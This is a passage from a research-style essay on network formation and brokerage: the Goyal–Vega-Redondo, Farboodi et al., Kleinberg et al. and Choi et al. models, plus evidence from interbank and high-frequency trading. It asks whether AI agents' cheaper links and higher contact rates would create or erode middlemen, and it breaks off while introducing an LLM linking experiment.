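The limit on how many relationships a person can maintain also has to be low enough to constrain the broker. Someone who can maintain 150 relationships can be the centre of a department of forty with or without an AI agent. The human limit is an obstacle to a single broker only in populations well above that size, so that is where extra capacity could change the outcome. A legal cap on links would not necessarily have the same effect as a natural one.

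### Who gets the centre, and who notices

Rubí-Barceló's working paper *Structural holes and densely connected communities* mentions two simpler explanations for brokers. Some people may form links more easily, perhaps because they communicate better, and others may not know enough about the network to see what they could gain by changing it. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, a star can arise without either. The participants are identical and know the whole network, so the model can't predict which of them will end up in the centre.

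A small difference between people may be enough to produce a single hub. Goyal describes a model he developed with Andrea Galeotti, in which people either gather information themselves or link to someone who has it. If one person can gather information slightly more cheaply than the rest, that person is always the only hub. But the hub doesn't necessarily earn more than the others. When everyone's costs are the same and one hub gathers all the information, the hub earns less than its followers, because gathering costs more than a link and the hub can't charge them for the information.

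If competition between routes removes only part of the rent, several brokers may become central. Goyal also cites a model by van der Leij, in 't Veld and Hommes in which banks on parallel routes can all earn something. Small initial differences in bank size grow until a core of large banks serves the rest, and with plausible parameters the model reproduces the pattern of lending between Dutch banks. A few central brokers may be more realistic than a single one.

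Limited information can also keep local monopolies separate. In Cabau and Tenev's model, participants' only payoff is their share of the intermediation they can see. If there are two separate star networks and nobody can see the whole network, the two centres have no reason to link, because each believes it is the only intermediary that matters and a link would reveal a rival. When everyone sees the whole network, at most one participant earns anything from brokerage in a pairwise stable network. Better information could therefore help to merge several local monopolies into one. But participants in the model gain nothing from reaching more people and links are free, so the result is hard to apply to markets where people want to trade.

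### Cheap links for one agent, or for everyone

None of these economists modelled AI agents, so the rest is deduced from their payoffs. Suppose first that an AI agent lowers the link cost for only one operator. With ten people and a link cost of 2 for everyone, a star is impossible because the centre would lose 1.5 units. If the operator's cost falls to 0.1 per link, a star becomes possible, with the operator earning 15.6 at the centre. The others still have a cost of 2 for their one link and earn 1.17 each. They would not bypass the centre, because a direct link between two of them would gain each only 1/6, less than its cost of 2.

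A network centred on one operator would be hard to start, because the first person to link to the operator would pay 2 units and receive half a unit. Joining covers its cost only once five others have joined, so the operator would have to persuade or subsidise the first five. It could afford to do so because of what it would expect to earn afterwards.

Cheap links can also protect a broker who is already in place. In the network of seven, B and E would each gain 1.02 units from a bypass when X is linked only to A and D. If X uses an agent to link directly to all six, X's rent rises. B and E also no longer have to pay A and D, so the bypass is worth only 0.50 to each. If a link costs B and E 0.8, they would build the bypass in the first case but not in the second.

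An operator may gain more than the people it connects, even without charging them to reach each other. In Jackson and Wolinsky's ten-member star, a centre whose links cost it nothing would earn 4.5, while the others would still earn 2.1 each. *Core and periphery in networks* presents a related model in which benefits also fade with distance. Its only equilibrium is a star in which the outer members pay for all the links and the centre earns the most. An AI service that thousands of people contact at their own expense is in much the same position as that centre.

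Now suppose that agents reduce the cost of a link to 0.1 for everyone. If each exchange is split equally, two people on the edge of a star would each be 0.067 better off after paying for a bypass, so the star would break up. A broker that sets its own price could keep its place by taking no more than $2c$, which is now 20% of each exchange, but its rent would fall from 12 units to 7.2. If the people it connects belong to close-knit groups of ten, a single bypass frees each of the two who build it from paying the broker on ten exchanges, and the ceiling drops to 2%. An outside observer would see the same network as before and could easily miss that the broker had lost most of its power to charge.

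This assumes that people, or their agents, look for better links. Istrate and Bonchiş (2020), in *Being Central on the Cheap*, study what happens when links cost almost nothing and participants have different goals. If everyone has the goals of the connections model, they all link to each other and there is no broker. But if some participants gain only from links to parts of the network they could not already reach, they stop after one link. The others form a fully linked core, and each one-link participant is attached to a single member of it. Someone content to reach the world through one assistant would be in that position. Every exchange they have would depend on whoever runs the assistant, even though they could easily add another link.

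## Does a higher contact rate turn a participant into a middleman?

In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, a broker's position depends only on who has a link with whom. But many exchanges don't depend on standing links. A bank with spare cash late in the afternoon can lend it to any bank that is short, and may well deal with the first one it reaches. AI agents' most obvious advantage over people is that they can make contact far more often, and that alone might make them middlemen.

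In *The Emergence of Market Structure*, Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2022) show when a higher contact rate would turn a trader into a middleman. They model an over-the-counter market, in which traders deal with each other in pairs instead of through a central exchange. They suggest that a trader might raise its contact rate by investing in "communication capacity", such as better information technology or more staff. AI agents would be another way to raise it.

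### Equal traders who make themselves unequal

Each trader in the model holds either one unit of an asset or none, and either wants a unit or doesn't. These preferences change at random, and there are exactly enough units for everyone who wants one. A trader is misaligned if it holds a unit it doesn't want or lacks one that it does. All traders are identical when they enter the market, and each then pays for a permanent contact rate. Meetings are random, except that others are twice as likely to meet a trader with twice the contact rate. If a deal would benefit two traders who meet, they make it and split the gain equally.

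When a trader with an unwanted unit meets someone who wants it, they trade and both are immediately better off. The trader may also sell the unit to someone who doesn't want it either. This happens when the buyer has a higher contact rate than the seller and so will find a final owner sooner. Farboodi and colleagues call this second kind of trade intermediation.

Suppose everyone starts with the same contact rate, so nobody has a reason to intermediate. A trader who becomes slightly faster can take unwanted positions from all the others, while one who becomes slightly slower can pass its own unwanted positions to any of them and also saves on contacts. The gain from intermediation is therefore V-shaped, with its lowest point at the rate everyone else has chosen.

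Simple arithmetic shows why nobody stays at that point. Let $a$ be the value of one more contact for a trader's own needs, and $c$ its cost. Let $k_1$ be the extra gain from serving others after adding one contact, and $k_2$ the extra gain from being served after dropping one. For small changes, adding a contact brings a net gain of $a+k_1-c$, and dropping one brings $c-a+k_2$. These add up to $k_1+k_2$, which is positive, so at least one of the moves must leave the trader better off, whatever a contact costs.

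The result holds only if the cost of contact rises smoothly. If a company sold agent capacity in fixed tiers, a jump in price above one tier could keep many operators at that tier.

### How unequal they become

When every contact costs the same, and the cost is low enough for trade to be worthwhile, traders' contact rates become extremely unequal. Farboodi and colleagues cap the contact rate and then raise the cap without limit. As the cap rises, the distribution of contact rates approaches one with a Pareto tail of index 2, which means that, at high rates, the share of traders above a given rate falls to a quarter each time that rate doubles.

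Fast traders account for a much larger share of meetings than of the population. In a pure Pareto distribution with index 2 and a minimum rate of 1, the share of traders with a rate above $x$ is $1/x^2$. Their share of meetings, counted by how often others meet them, is

$$\frac{\int_x^\infty \lambda\cdot 2\lambda^{-3}\,d\lambda}{\int_1^\infty \lambda\cdot 2\lambda^{-3}\,d\lambda}=\frac{1}{x}$$

| Contact rate above | Share of traders | Share of meetings |
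|---|---|---|
| 2 times the minimum | 25% | 50% |
| 10 times the minimum | 1% | 10% |
| 100 times the minimum | 0.01% | 1% |

Meetings are more concentrated in the model than in a pure Pareto distribution, where the share in the last column shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In the model, that share levels off above zero because a positive fraction of meetings are with traders whose contact rate is infinite. Farboodi and colleagues reserve the word "middlemen" for these traders, who make up a vanishing fraction of the population. No one in a real market can have an infinite contact rate, so the nearest equivalent would be a handful of firms that everyone deals with.

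Unlike the trader at the centre of a star network, these middlemen earn no more than anyone else after paying for their contacts. If one contact rate left traders better off than the others, every trader would choose it. So in this model, higher capacity can make a trader a middleman, but being a middleman doesn't bring lasting profit. Lasting profit would require some difference between traders. For example, an operator whose agents made contact more cheaply than its rivals' could match any rival's contact rate and keep the saving.

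Real over-the-counter markets look much like the model. Farboodi and colleagues cite research on German interbank lending, in which fewer than 3% of banks form a tightly connected core, although almost 93% intermediate at least occasionally. In American corporate bonds, the 50 most active dealers account for 80% of transactions. Several markets also have a Pareto tail in the number of trading partners. The tail is limited evidence for the model, because the simplest textbook model of preferential attachment also produces a tail of index 2, without any choice of contact rate. The general version of Farboodi and colleagues' model can also reproduce any distribution if the cost of contact takes the right form.

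### When contact costs almost nothing

In the model, middlemen remain even when contact costs so little that everyone can search for themselves. If buyers and sellers found each other instantly, 100 changes in what traders want would lead to 50 sales, each satisfying one buyer and one seller. As the cost of contact approaches zero, the model instead produces about 246 sales for every 100 changes.

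| Seller | Buyer | Sales per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trader | Middleman | 50 |
| Middleman | Middleman | 50 |
| Middleman | Ordinary trader | 50 |
| Ordinary trader | Ordinary trader | 96 |

Middlemen are thus involved in about 61% of sales. When contact is easy, nearly everyone already has what they want, so a trader with a unit to sell hardly ever meets one who needs it. But the trader meets plenty of faster traders and sells to one of them. The unit passes to faster and faster traders until it reaches a middleman, who then finds another middleman who needs a unit.

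This result is compatible with the earlier one, that making links easier to form for everyone breaks up a star, because the two models assume different obstacles. In the star, two people on the edge already know that they want to deal with each other and only have to form a link. Here, a seller doesn't know who wants to buy at that moment and can't look it up. Easier contact therefore does more to help people bypass a broker when they already know whom to contact.

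Whether middlemen survive also depends on contact rates having no practical ceiling. With a fixed ceiling, if contact becomes cheap enough, all traders choose the maximum rate and intermediation stops. Farboodi and colleagues regard the ceiling as a technical device and prefer the version of their model without one. AI agents could face a real ceiling, since a messaging service might allow every account the same number of messages an hour, but operators could get around it by opening more accounts.

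### Useful, but overbuilt

The middlemen in this model are useful because they move assets faster to people who want them. Farboodi and colleagues consider a planner who could set everyone's contact rate and decide which trades took place, but could not help traders find each other. This planner would also choose unequal rates, with middlemen and the same Pareto tail.

But the planner would have traders invest less in contact. A trader who increases its contact rate takes the place of someone else that other traders would have met, without giving them any more meetings. It ignores the loss of those other meetings when deciding how much to invest. The trader also gets only half the gain from each deal it makes possible, which encourages it to invest too little, but on balance traders still invest too much. If all the others had the contact rates that the planner wanted, a single trader could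 increase its profit without limit by continuing to raise its own rate.

Farboodi and colleagues derive taxes and subsidies that would correct this. Traders would pay a tax while well aligned and receive a subsidy while misaligned. A slower trader who sold an unwanted unit to a faster one would lose the subsidy, and so would ask for a better price. This would strengthen slower traders' bargaining position and make speed less profitable. The tax burden per trade should be heaviest on deals between two fast traders, which create the least value, and lightest when a trade between two slow traders leaves both well aligned. With these taxes and subsidies, the market would have fewer meetings overall, but a larger share of them would involve middlemen.

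By contrast, a ban on intermediation stops traders with the same wants from dealing with each other. If contacts don't get cheaper as a trader buys more of them, this removes the only reason to choose different contact rates, so everyone chooses the same one. But equal contact rates are a poor sign of a healthy market, because under the ban traders with unwanted units have to keep them until they happen to meet someone who wants one.

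### Middlemen who add nothing

Two of the same economists have also shown how middlemen could emerge without being useful. *Intermediation as Rent Extraction* (Farboodi, Jarosch and colleagues, 2018) models a market in which everyone makes contact at the same rate and traders differ only in how well they bargain. Tough traders can commit to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, for instance by sending a representative who has no authority to change the price. Soft traders can't, so a tough trader gets the whole gain from any deal with a soft one.

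If two soft traders would agree on a price of $100, a tough trader might buy from a soft seller at $90 and sell to a soft buyer at $110. It can do this without wanting the asset or finding buyers faster than others do. The seller accepts because waiting for a better offer is worth no more than $90. In this model, the same number of people have what they want with or without tough traders. Apart from what tough traders spend on becoming tough, the only difference is who gets the money.

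Tough traders still become the middlemen if they are slightly slower than the others, but they then make the market less efficient. The asset moves from the faster, soft traders to the tough ones because tough traders can get a better price, even though it would be more efficient for the soft traders to take over unwanted positions.

Easier contact can make outcomes worse. A tough trader gains less from each deal because the other side has better alternatives, but more frequent deals outweigh that loss, so more traders pay to become tough. To illustrate with the paper's formulas, suppose each trader meets 30 others for every change in what it wants, and being tough costs 65% of the benefit that perfect trading would bring the average trader.

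| | 30 meetings | 33.3 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gains that trade achieves | 60% | 61.5% |
| Traders who pay to be tough | 65% | 79% |
| Possible gains left after that cost | 18% | 10% |

Raising contact by about 11% improves trading slightly but removes more than two-fifths of what traders have left. But the same market has a second stable outcome, in which nobody pays to be tough and traders keep the full 60% or 61.5%. Which outcome occurs depends on what traders expect each other to do.

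Prices can distinguish the two kinds of middleman. If traders are central because they are fast, an asset is worth more in their hands, so a seller should get a better price from them. If they are central because they bargain well, a seller should get a worse price. Farboodi and colleagues tested this on overnight loans between Indonesian banks from 2006 to 2017, treating the lender as the seller and the interest rate as the price. They divided banks into four groups by betweenness. After they allowed for the day and hour of the loan, the most central borrowers paid 0.12 percentage points less than the least central borrowers, and the most central lenders charged 0.10 percentage points more than the least central lenders.

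Both theories predict that central lenders charge more, so choosing between them depends on the comparison of borrowers. Banks at the center of the network might also pay less because they are safer borrowers. That is less likely here than in most loan markets, because nearly all the loans went through human brokers who revealed the banks' names only after the two sides had agreed on a rate. In the published article, Farboodi, Jarosch and colleagues (2025) also conclude that the prices fit only the bargaining theory. This evidence comes from one market, and speed may matter more in others.

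In this model, a consistent bargaining advantage is enough to create a broker. Early evidence in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that weaker AI agents lose negotiations to stronger ones. If a few operators' agents negotiate better than the rest, those operators could become middlemen without making more contacts than anyone else. A researcher could not tell from the agents' central position alone whether the operators were providing a service, but could check whether the people who dealt with them got better or worse terms.

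### One fast firm between two exchanges

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, are an existing example of very fast participants entering a market of slower ones. In April 2007, a new electronic exchange called Chi-X began trading Dutch and German shares in competition with the national exchanges. *High frequency trading and the new market makers* (Menkveld, 2013) examines one large firm that took part in 64.4% of trades on Chi-X and 8.1% of trades on the established market. In four out of five of its trades, the firm had posted a price that someone else accepted.

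The firm behaved much like the fast traders in the contact-rate model. The working paper behind the article, Menkveld (2010), estimates that per trade the firm earned €1.55 after fees from the gap between its buying and selling prices, and lost €0.68 because prices moved against it while it held shares. It ended most days holding no shares. It was also a broker in Burt's sense, because it connected two exchanges and many investors lacked the technology to check both.

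Other traders seem to have benefited. Chi-X had only 1–2% of trading in its first months, but its share rose above 10% when the firm arrived, and the gap between buying and selling prices fell by half. The firm may not have caused all of this, because competition between the exchanges' clearing houses also cut their fees by 50–60% in Chi-X's first year. Menkveld and Jovanovic (2011) found in *Middlemen in Limit-Order Markets* that the entry of fast traders reduced the risk of dealing with someone better informed by 23% and increased trade by 17%. But in the model they fitted to the data, the share of possible gains that traders achieved rose by only about one percentage point.

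Menkveld saw the firm's high profits as a reward for the risk of entering an untested market and expected rivals to reduce them. The data covered too short a period to show whether they did.

### Races that only one firm can win

Speed can also let a firm take advantage of people who have posted a price. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on others for a moment. Fast firms race to accept those offers before their owners can cancel them. Everyone in the race has seen the same public news, so the winner contributes almost nothing except being first.

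Ordinary market data omit the losers of these races because failed orders don't appear in the list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. They found 537 races a day for the average company among the 100 largest. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races made up around 22% of trading volume in those companies' shares.

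| Firms | Races won | Races lost | Offers taken in races | Offers that others took in races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six most active | 82% | 87% | about 80% | about 42% |
| All others | 18% | 13% | about 20% | about 58% |

The three most active firms won about 55% of the races. The six firms took far more offers than they lost, and the difference came largely from everyone else. Anyone who posts a price has to allow for losing some of these races, so they offer everybody slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminated the races, for example by processing orders in frequent batches, would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

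In the contact-rate model, a trader with a few more contacts gets a little more business, but in a race the first firm gets the trade, however small its lead. If every firm paid to double its speed, there would still be only one winner. Menkveld and Zoican (2014), in *Need for Speed?*, argue that a faster exchange can make trading more expensive. The fast firms that post prices more often meet fast firms trying to exploit them, and less often meet ordinary investors, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices.

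The concentration in London doesn't mean that the six firms were essential intermediaries. They had an advantage that was hard to match, but they competed with each other hundreds of times a day and could not stop investors from trading without them.

European share trading has changed since the period covered by the Dutch and London data. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that continuous public trading, the kind in which these races happen, declined between 2022 and 2025, while trading moved to closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and private venues run by dealers. Trading on those private venues was 46% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Markets Media's *SIs Surge as Europe's Equity Markets Hit Records* (2025). *State of the Capital Markets 2025* (2025), from the Dutch financial regulator AFM,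 describes increasing concentration among the top firms in share trading. If large dealers are gaining share while trading moves away from continuous markets, speed is probably not the only thing that keeps them as middlemen, because a dealer that runs a venue also has some control over access to it.

### Selling a share and passing on a message

When a middleman buys a share, the seller no longer has it. An agent that passes on information still has it and can sell it again, but so can whoever receives it. The sender also has less reason to give the information to a faster participant, because the sender can give it to one person and still send it to others.

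Farboodi and colleagues note a similar contrast with models of social networks in which people choose how much to socialise. Identical people in those models generally choose the same amount of contact, which Farboodi and colleagues attribute to the absence of intermediaries, since nobody makes contacts on another person's behalf. An agent that posts more often than everyone else in a forum may get more attention, but this theory gives no reason to expect it to become a broker. The researchers suspect that middlemen could also help spread information in financial markets, but leave that to future research.

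Shares are also easier to pass on than most things people discuss. One share in a company is as good as another, so a middleman needs to know very little about the next buyer. A request for legal advice or for an introduction to a possible business partner has to reach a particular person, and finding them takes judgement as well as speed. The model also lets a trader buy as many meetings as it likes, whereas an agent that deals with people is limited by how much time those people have to reply.

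The theory fits AI agents best where they pass on work. Suppose an agent accepts a translation job that it can't do well. It could search for a capable agent itself, or hand the job to an agent in touch with hundreds of others and let that one search. Like an unwanted share, the job would move towards the agents with the most contacts. But with a good public directory of what each agent can do, the first agent could go straight to a translator, and having many contacts would be much less useful.

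Operators can also start extra copies of an agent when they need them and stop them minutes later. In the contact-rate model, the motive for intermediation disappears if traders can change their contact rates freely at any time, because a trader with an unwanted unit can raise its rate until the unit is sold. Renting agents gives operators close to this much flexibility. An operator's accounts, permissions and record of past dealings take longer to build, so they may matter more than the number of agents in determining who becomes a middleman.

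## Can others link around a broker?

Burt expected a broker's advantage to disappear as other people responded to it. Economists and sociologists have modelled those responses and reached conflicting results, mostly because they assume different things about what it takes to form and maintain a link and who benefits from it.

### If everyone wants low constraint

In *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes*, Buskens and van de Rijt (2008) turned Burt's expectation into a model in which each person tries to minimise their constraint, and so wants many contacts who have no links with each other. As Cabau and Tenev summarise the result, nobody can keep a structural advantage in the long run, and people share the benefits evenly in the dominant stable networks.

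A broker's advantage is hard to keep when the people around the broker can link to each other. Suppose one person is linked to nine others who have no links among themselves. The person at the centre has a constraint of 0.11, and each of the others has 1.00. If two of the nine link to each other, their constraint falls to 0.87 and the centre's rises to 0.14. Constraint doesn't count the effort of forming or keeping a link, so by this measure linking only benefits the two, and the other seven have the same incentive.

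Suppose the ten people form two sets of five. Each person is linked to all five people in the other set and to nobody in their own. Each person's contacts are strangers to each other, so everyone has a constraint of 0.20. Dropping a link would raise that person's constraint to 0.25, and adding one would raise it to 0.30 because the new contact already knows all the old ones.

By Burt's measure, all ten are now successful brokers, but none of them has any power over the others. Two people in the same set share five contacts and can go through any of them, so nobody would collect any rent in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's scheme. As in the network of seven, constraint doesn't capture these alternative routes, but they would matter a great deal to someone who earns money by connecting others.

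### Rivals in the same gap

Kleinberg, Suri and colleagues (2008), in *Strategic Network Formation with Structural Holes*, make a broker's reward depend on the number of rivals. In the simplest version of their model, a direct contact is worth $\alpha$. If two people have no direct link, those who connect them in two steps share a reward of $2\alpha$. Longer routes earn nothing. One person pays for each link, at a cost of 1, and both can use it. Person $u$ therefore receives

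$$\alpha\,d_u+\sum_{v,w}\frac{2\alpha}{r_{vw}}-b_u$$

where $d_u$ is the number of $u$'s contacts and $b_u$ the number of links $u$ has paid for. The sum runs over pairs of $u$'s contacts who have no link with each other, and $r_{vw}$ is the number of people who connect $v$ and $w$.

Suppose ten people start with no links, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first to act links to all nine others, becomes the only connection for 36 pairs and earns 31.5. The second person links to the remaining eight and takes half the brokerage, which cuts the first person's payoff to 9.5. That payoff falls to 2.5 when a third person does the same, and to −0.75 with a fourth. A fifth person would be worse off joining them. The four brokers then save money by dropping their links with each other, and each ends up with 0.75. The six people who paid for no links get 3.0 each.

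Kleinberg and colleagues prove that people who take turns in this way, starting from an empty network, always settle into layers like these, with links only between layers. The number of people who become brokers depends on the value of a contact relative to the cost of a link.

| Worth of a contact (a link costs 1) | Stable network of ten | Payoff of those who pay for most links | Payoff of those who pay for none |
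|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | One person has links to the other nine | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Four people have links to the same six | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | Everyone has links to all but one person | 0.1 | 8.1 |

Moving down the table has the same effect as lowering the cost of links for everyone. A lone broker survives only in the top row, where a second person would lose 0.8 by copying the first. In the bottom row, all ten earn the same amount from brokerage, and their payoffs differ only because some paid for more links than others. By this arithmetic, the first-mover advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues describe exists only in the top row.

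A larger population also attracts rival brokers. With a thousand people and a contact worth 0.2, 199 brokers replace the single central one, and they all serve the same 801 people. Each broker earns about 3, while each person they serve earns about 50.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the two models produce similar networks when every link requires the same resources. In Buskens and van de Rijt's model, people end up with equal payoffs because a link counts the same for both people who share it. In the other model, only one of them supplies the resources for the link, so identical people end up with unequal payoffs, though the brokers often do badly.

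### When distant links cost more

Brokers do much better in Kleinberg and colleagues' second version, where the cost of a link depends on how far apart two people are in an organisation. A link between the closest colleagues costs 1, and the cost doubles with each further level of the hierarchy between them. In an organisation of 512, a link to anyone in the other half costs 256.

In simulations with 512 people, a few individuals linked to almost everyone, while most linked only to the colleagues nearest to them. Kleinberg and colleagues have proved that in any stable network where being the only connection for a pair is worth more than 4/3, somebody must have links to a fixed fraction of the population, however large the population grows. The average number of links per person grows no faster than the square root of the population. They haven't proved, however, that a stable network exists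 for every size of organisation.

This is because somebody will always find it worthwhile to span the largest gap. If nobody did, one person could link to everyone and become the only connection between the two halves, joining the $n^2/4$ pairs with one person in each. Those links would cost less than $n^2/3$ in total. But copying the hub is expensive: in the organisation of 512, linking to everyone costs 87,381, and three-quarters of that is for links to the other half. If every link cost 1, the total would be 511.

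Rubí-Barceló reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that large groups are the hardest for a broker to keep control of. He assumes that a link between communities costs the same however large they grow, and that people can trade over any distance. In Kleinberg and colleagues' hierarchy, distant links cost more as the organisation grows, and connections longer than two steps bring no benefit, so a single link around the broker gives little useful access.

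AI agents could change which model fits. If they made distant links as easy as near ones for everyone, the difficulty of distant links would no longer keep out the hub's rivals. If they did so for only one operator, that operator would be the most likely to become the hub.

### A star that nobody has a reason to break

In Cabau and Tenev's model, links are free and participants care only about their share of the brokerage they can see. A star is pairwise stable in this model, no matter how far participants can see through the network. "Augmented stars", in which outer participants may link to each other as long as no cycle includes all of them, are also pairwise stable.

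In a star of ten, the centre is essential for 36 pairs. Suppose the nine others link up into one group of four and another of five. The centre is now essential for only 20 pairs, but nobody else is essential for any, so its share is still 100%. A single link between the two groups would cut its payoff to zero. The two people who could build it earn nothing now and would earn nothing afterwards, so they have no reason to do so, unlike a customer who would save a fee by dealing directly.

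### Introductions that brokers withhold

In all these models, people can form a link without the broker's help. In practice, they often need someone to introduce them. *Making Friends Meet* (Siedlarek, 2022) cites a study of New York's clothing industry by the sociologist Brian Uzzi, in which firms often found new business partners through a shared partner who established trust between them. In Siedlarek's own model, two people with a common contact can form a link more easily if that contact introduces them, but all three must agree.

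Suppose a direct deal is worth 1 to two people together, before the cost of their link. Through a broker it is worth 0.8, and the broker keeps 0.3 of that, leaving them 0.5. Setting up a link on their own would cost them 0.5, so they would gain nothing by switching. If the broker introduces them, the link costs only 0.1, which leaves them with 0.9. They gain 0.4 and the broker loses 0.3, so a broker who gets nothing in return should refuse. But they could pay the broker 0.35 for the introduction, and all three would be better off.

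However, the broker may lose more than one fee. Once the two have met, each can connect the other to people the broker used to serve. If that costs the broker another 0.2, its total loss is 0.5. The pair gains only 0.4, so they can't pay the broker enough to cover its loss from introducing them.

Siedlarek finds that stable networks tend to be close-knit because brokers make many introductions, and that the unused opportunities for introductions are between close-knit groups. People in different groups are also the least likely to have another mutual contact who could vouch for them.

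A bypass also has to last. Burt's *Bridge decay* (2002), a study of bankers, found that ties between groups lapse faster than ties between people who have contacts in common. This makes a broker's position hard to maintain, but it usually makes a bypass hard to maintain too, since most bypasses are also ties between groups. If B and E lose touch in the network of seven, X becomes essential again without doing anything. Agents that keep up routine contact could help X maintain its ties or help B and E maintain theirs. They would help B and E more if X was already good at keeping in touch.

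### Cycles and hubs in the laboratory

Several of these models predict more than one stable network, so it matters what people do when money is at stake. In *Brokerage*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2022) had groups of 10, 50 and 100 people build trading networks on computers. Each pair of people connected directly or through others produced 10 points. A link cost each side 8 points in the groups of 10, 40 in the groups of 50 and 80 in the groups of 100.

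Participants could see the whole network and everyone's earnings. A link formed if two people each proposed it to the other. Each group played six rounds of six minutes, with a practice round at the start and a practice minute in every round.

The experiment compared two ways of paying brokers. Under criticality pricing, Goyal and Vega-Redondo's rule, only essential intermediaries earned anything. Under betweenness pricing, anyone on the shortest route earned a share even if a longer route existed.

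| Group size | Highest payoff ÷ median, criticality pricing | Highest payoff ÷ median, betweenness pricing | The same ratio in a perfect star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 3 | about 2 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 2 to 3 | about 16 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 2 to 3 | about 35 | 34.7 |

Under criticality pricing, people linked around brokers by building connected cycles. In the largest groups, the most common choice was to hold exactly two links. Participants who did so averaged 314 points, close to the 335 each would earn in a perfect cycle. Under betweenness pricing, a few hubs held a disproportionate share of the links and earned far more than everyone else.

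Choi and colleagues report averages but not how many groups formed a hub. In an earlier version of the study, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2020) tested each pricing rule on four groups of 50 and described the pattern as robust across groups and rounds. Hubs in that version earned more than 12 times the median payoff. The published article, *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks* (2023), reports the same contrast between cycles and hubs.

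The cycles are evidence against Goyal and Vega-Redondo's prediction that a star will form. A star was also pairwise stable at all three link costs, but participants didn't build one under the payoff rule the prediction assumes. This is probably because two people must act together to make the swap that breaks up a cycle, and participants could change only one proposal at a time and couldn't make binding agreements.

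Under betweenness pricing, hubs began to form when people on long routes accepted many link proposals, because a shorter route meant fewer brokers to pay. Once a hub emerged, most of them did best by keeping a single link to it. In groups of 100, people with 10 to 15 links, who had tried and failed to become hubs, lost 112 points on average, while those with one link earned 176. The extra links also made the large groups less efficient.

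People's habits may have helped the winner. In a later paper, *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that behaviour in linking experiments fits a model in which people make the best immediate choice and target whoever has the most connections, a form of preferential attachment.

Earlier experiments had failed to produce star networks, and some researchers attributed this to a dislike of inequality. Choi and colleagues suggest that this dislike weakens in large groups if people compare themselves with the average of everyone else. For example, if one person earns $10 and the rest earn $1 each, a person earning $1 is behind the others by an average of $1 in a group of ten, but only about 9 cents in a group of a hundred.

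Which pricing rule suits AI agents depends on how much worse a longer route is than a short one. If agents can pass a request along a chain quickly and without errors, the two are almost equally good, and a broker who isn't essential should struggle to charge for its position. If every extra step adds delay or another party to trust, betweenness pricing is more realistic. The experiment also provides little evidence about very cheap links. In theory, even under betweenness pricing, everyone links to everyone once a link costs each side less than a sixth of a trade's value, or 1.67 points here. The lowest cost that Choi and colleagues tested was almost five times that.

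A second route doesn't always eliminate the broker's rent either. *Trading in Complex Networks* (2019) placed people in fixed networks of 26 and let intermediaries set their own prices. The intermediaries made large profits in every network, and their location had little effect on what they charged, so the profits probably didn't go only to people whom others couldn't avoid. Prices were lower in a random network than in a "small world" network with the same average number of links, where trade broke down in almost a third of cases. People who build a bypass may therefore still have to shop around to save money.

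### When an agent would help people around a broker

Participants in the linking experiments didn't have to look for a partner, because everyone was on the screen. Outside the laboratory, a broker's clients often don't know who the broker deals with on the other side. Suppose a small manufacturer orders a part 30 times a year through a distributor and would save $20 an order, or $600 a year, by buying directly from the supplier. Finding the supplier would take $250 of staff time, and setting up contracts and payments would cost $300. The supplier wants a deposit because it doesn't know the manufacturer, which would cost another $200. Switching would therefore cost $750 and save $600 in the first year, so a manufacturer that looks only a year ahead stays with the distributor.

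If an AI agent cuts the search to $20 and the set-up to $80, the bypass costs $300 in total and is clearly worth building. If it cuts only the search, the bypass costs $520, and the remaining $80 gain might not seem worth the trouble. The savings have to go to the manufacturer, because an agent that works only for the distributor doesn't make the bypass any cheaper.

The deposit is harder for an agent to remove. In Siedlarek's account, a mutual contact supplies trust as well as an address, and an agent that finds the supplier's address supplies only the address. The agent could show a record of the manufacturer's on-time payments, but the supplier would have to believe it, and the distributor may be the only one who can confirm it. A payment history that the manufacturer can take with it, or a reference from another supplier, would make bypassing the distributor much cheaper. If the supplier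 refuses to deal with strangers on any terms, faster search won't help the manufacturer.

Others can link around a broker only if the broker is also unable to block the contact. In Siedlarek's model, a broker can refuse to introduce two people but can't stop them from linking at full cost. A real distributor may hide its suppliers' names or forbid them by contract to sell directly. If it runs the messaging service the two sides use, it can filter out any message that contains an address. The manufacturer's agent might then identify the right supplier within seconds but be unable to reach it, unless access rules require the distributor to let the message through.

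## Whom do AI agents choose to link with in experiments?

An AI agent looking for a new supplier decides which suppliers to contact. If most agents choose the same ones, a few participants could become hubs with most of the links, however easy links are to form. In several experiments where AI agents chose their own contacts, hubs often formed. But the researchers decided which candidates each agent saw and what it knew about them, and those decisions can also produce hubs.

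None of these experiments gave some agents more communication capacity than others. They mostly counted links or messages, and did not measure whether an agent was the only route between others. They are evidence about which partners agents prefer, which is an early step in how capacity could lead to power.

### Choosing by the number of links

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) collected more than a million link decisions from four models that are now old: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku. Each network began with four members, all linked to each other, and grew one member at a time. Each newcomer saw a random selection of 10 or 50 existing members and had to link to two, three or five of them. In the simplest version of the experiment, it saw only how many links each candidate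 had.

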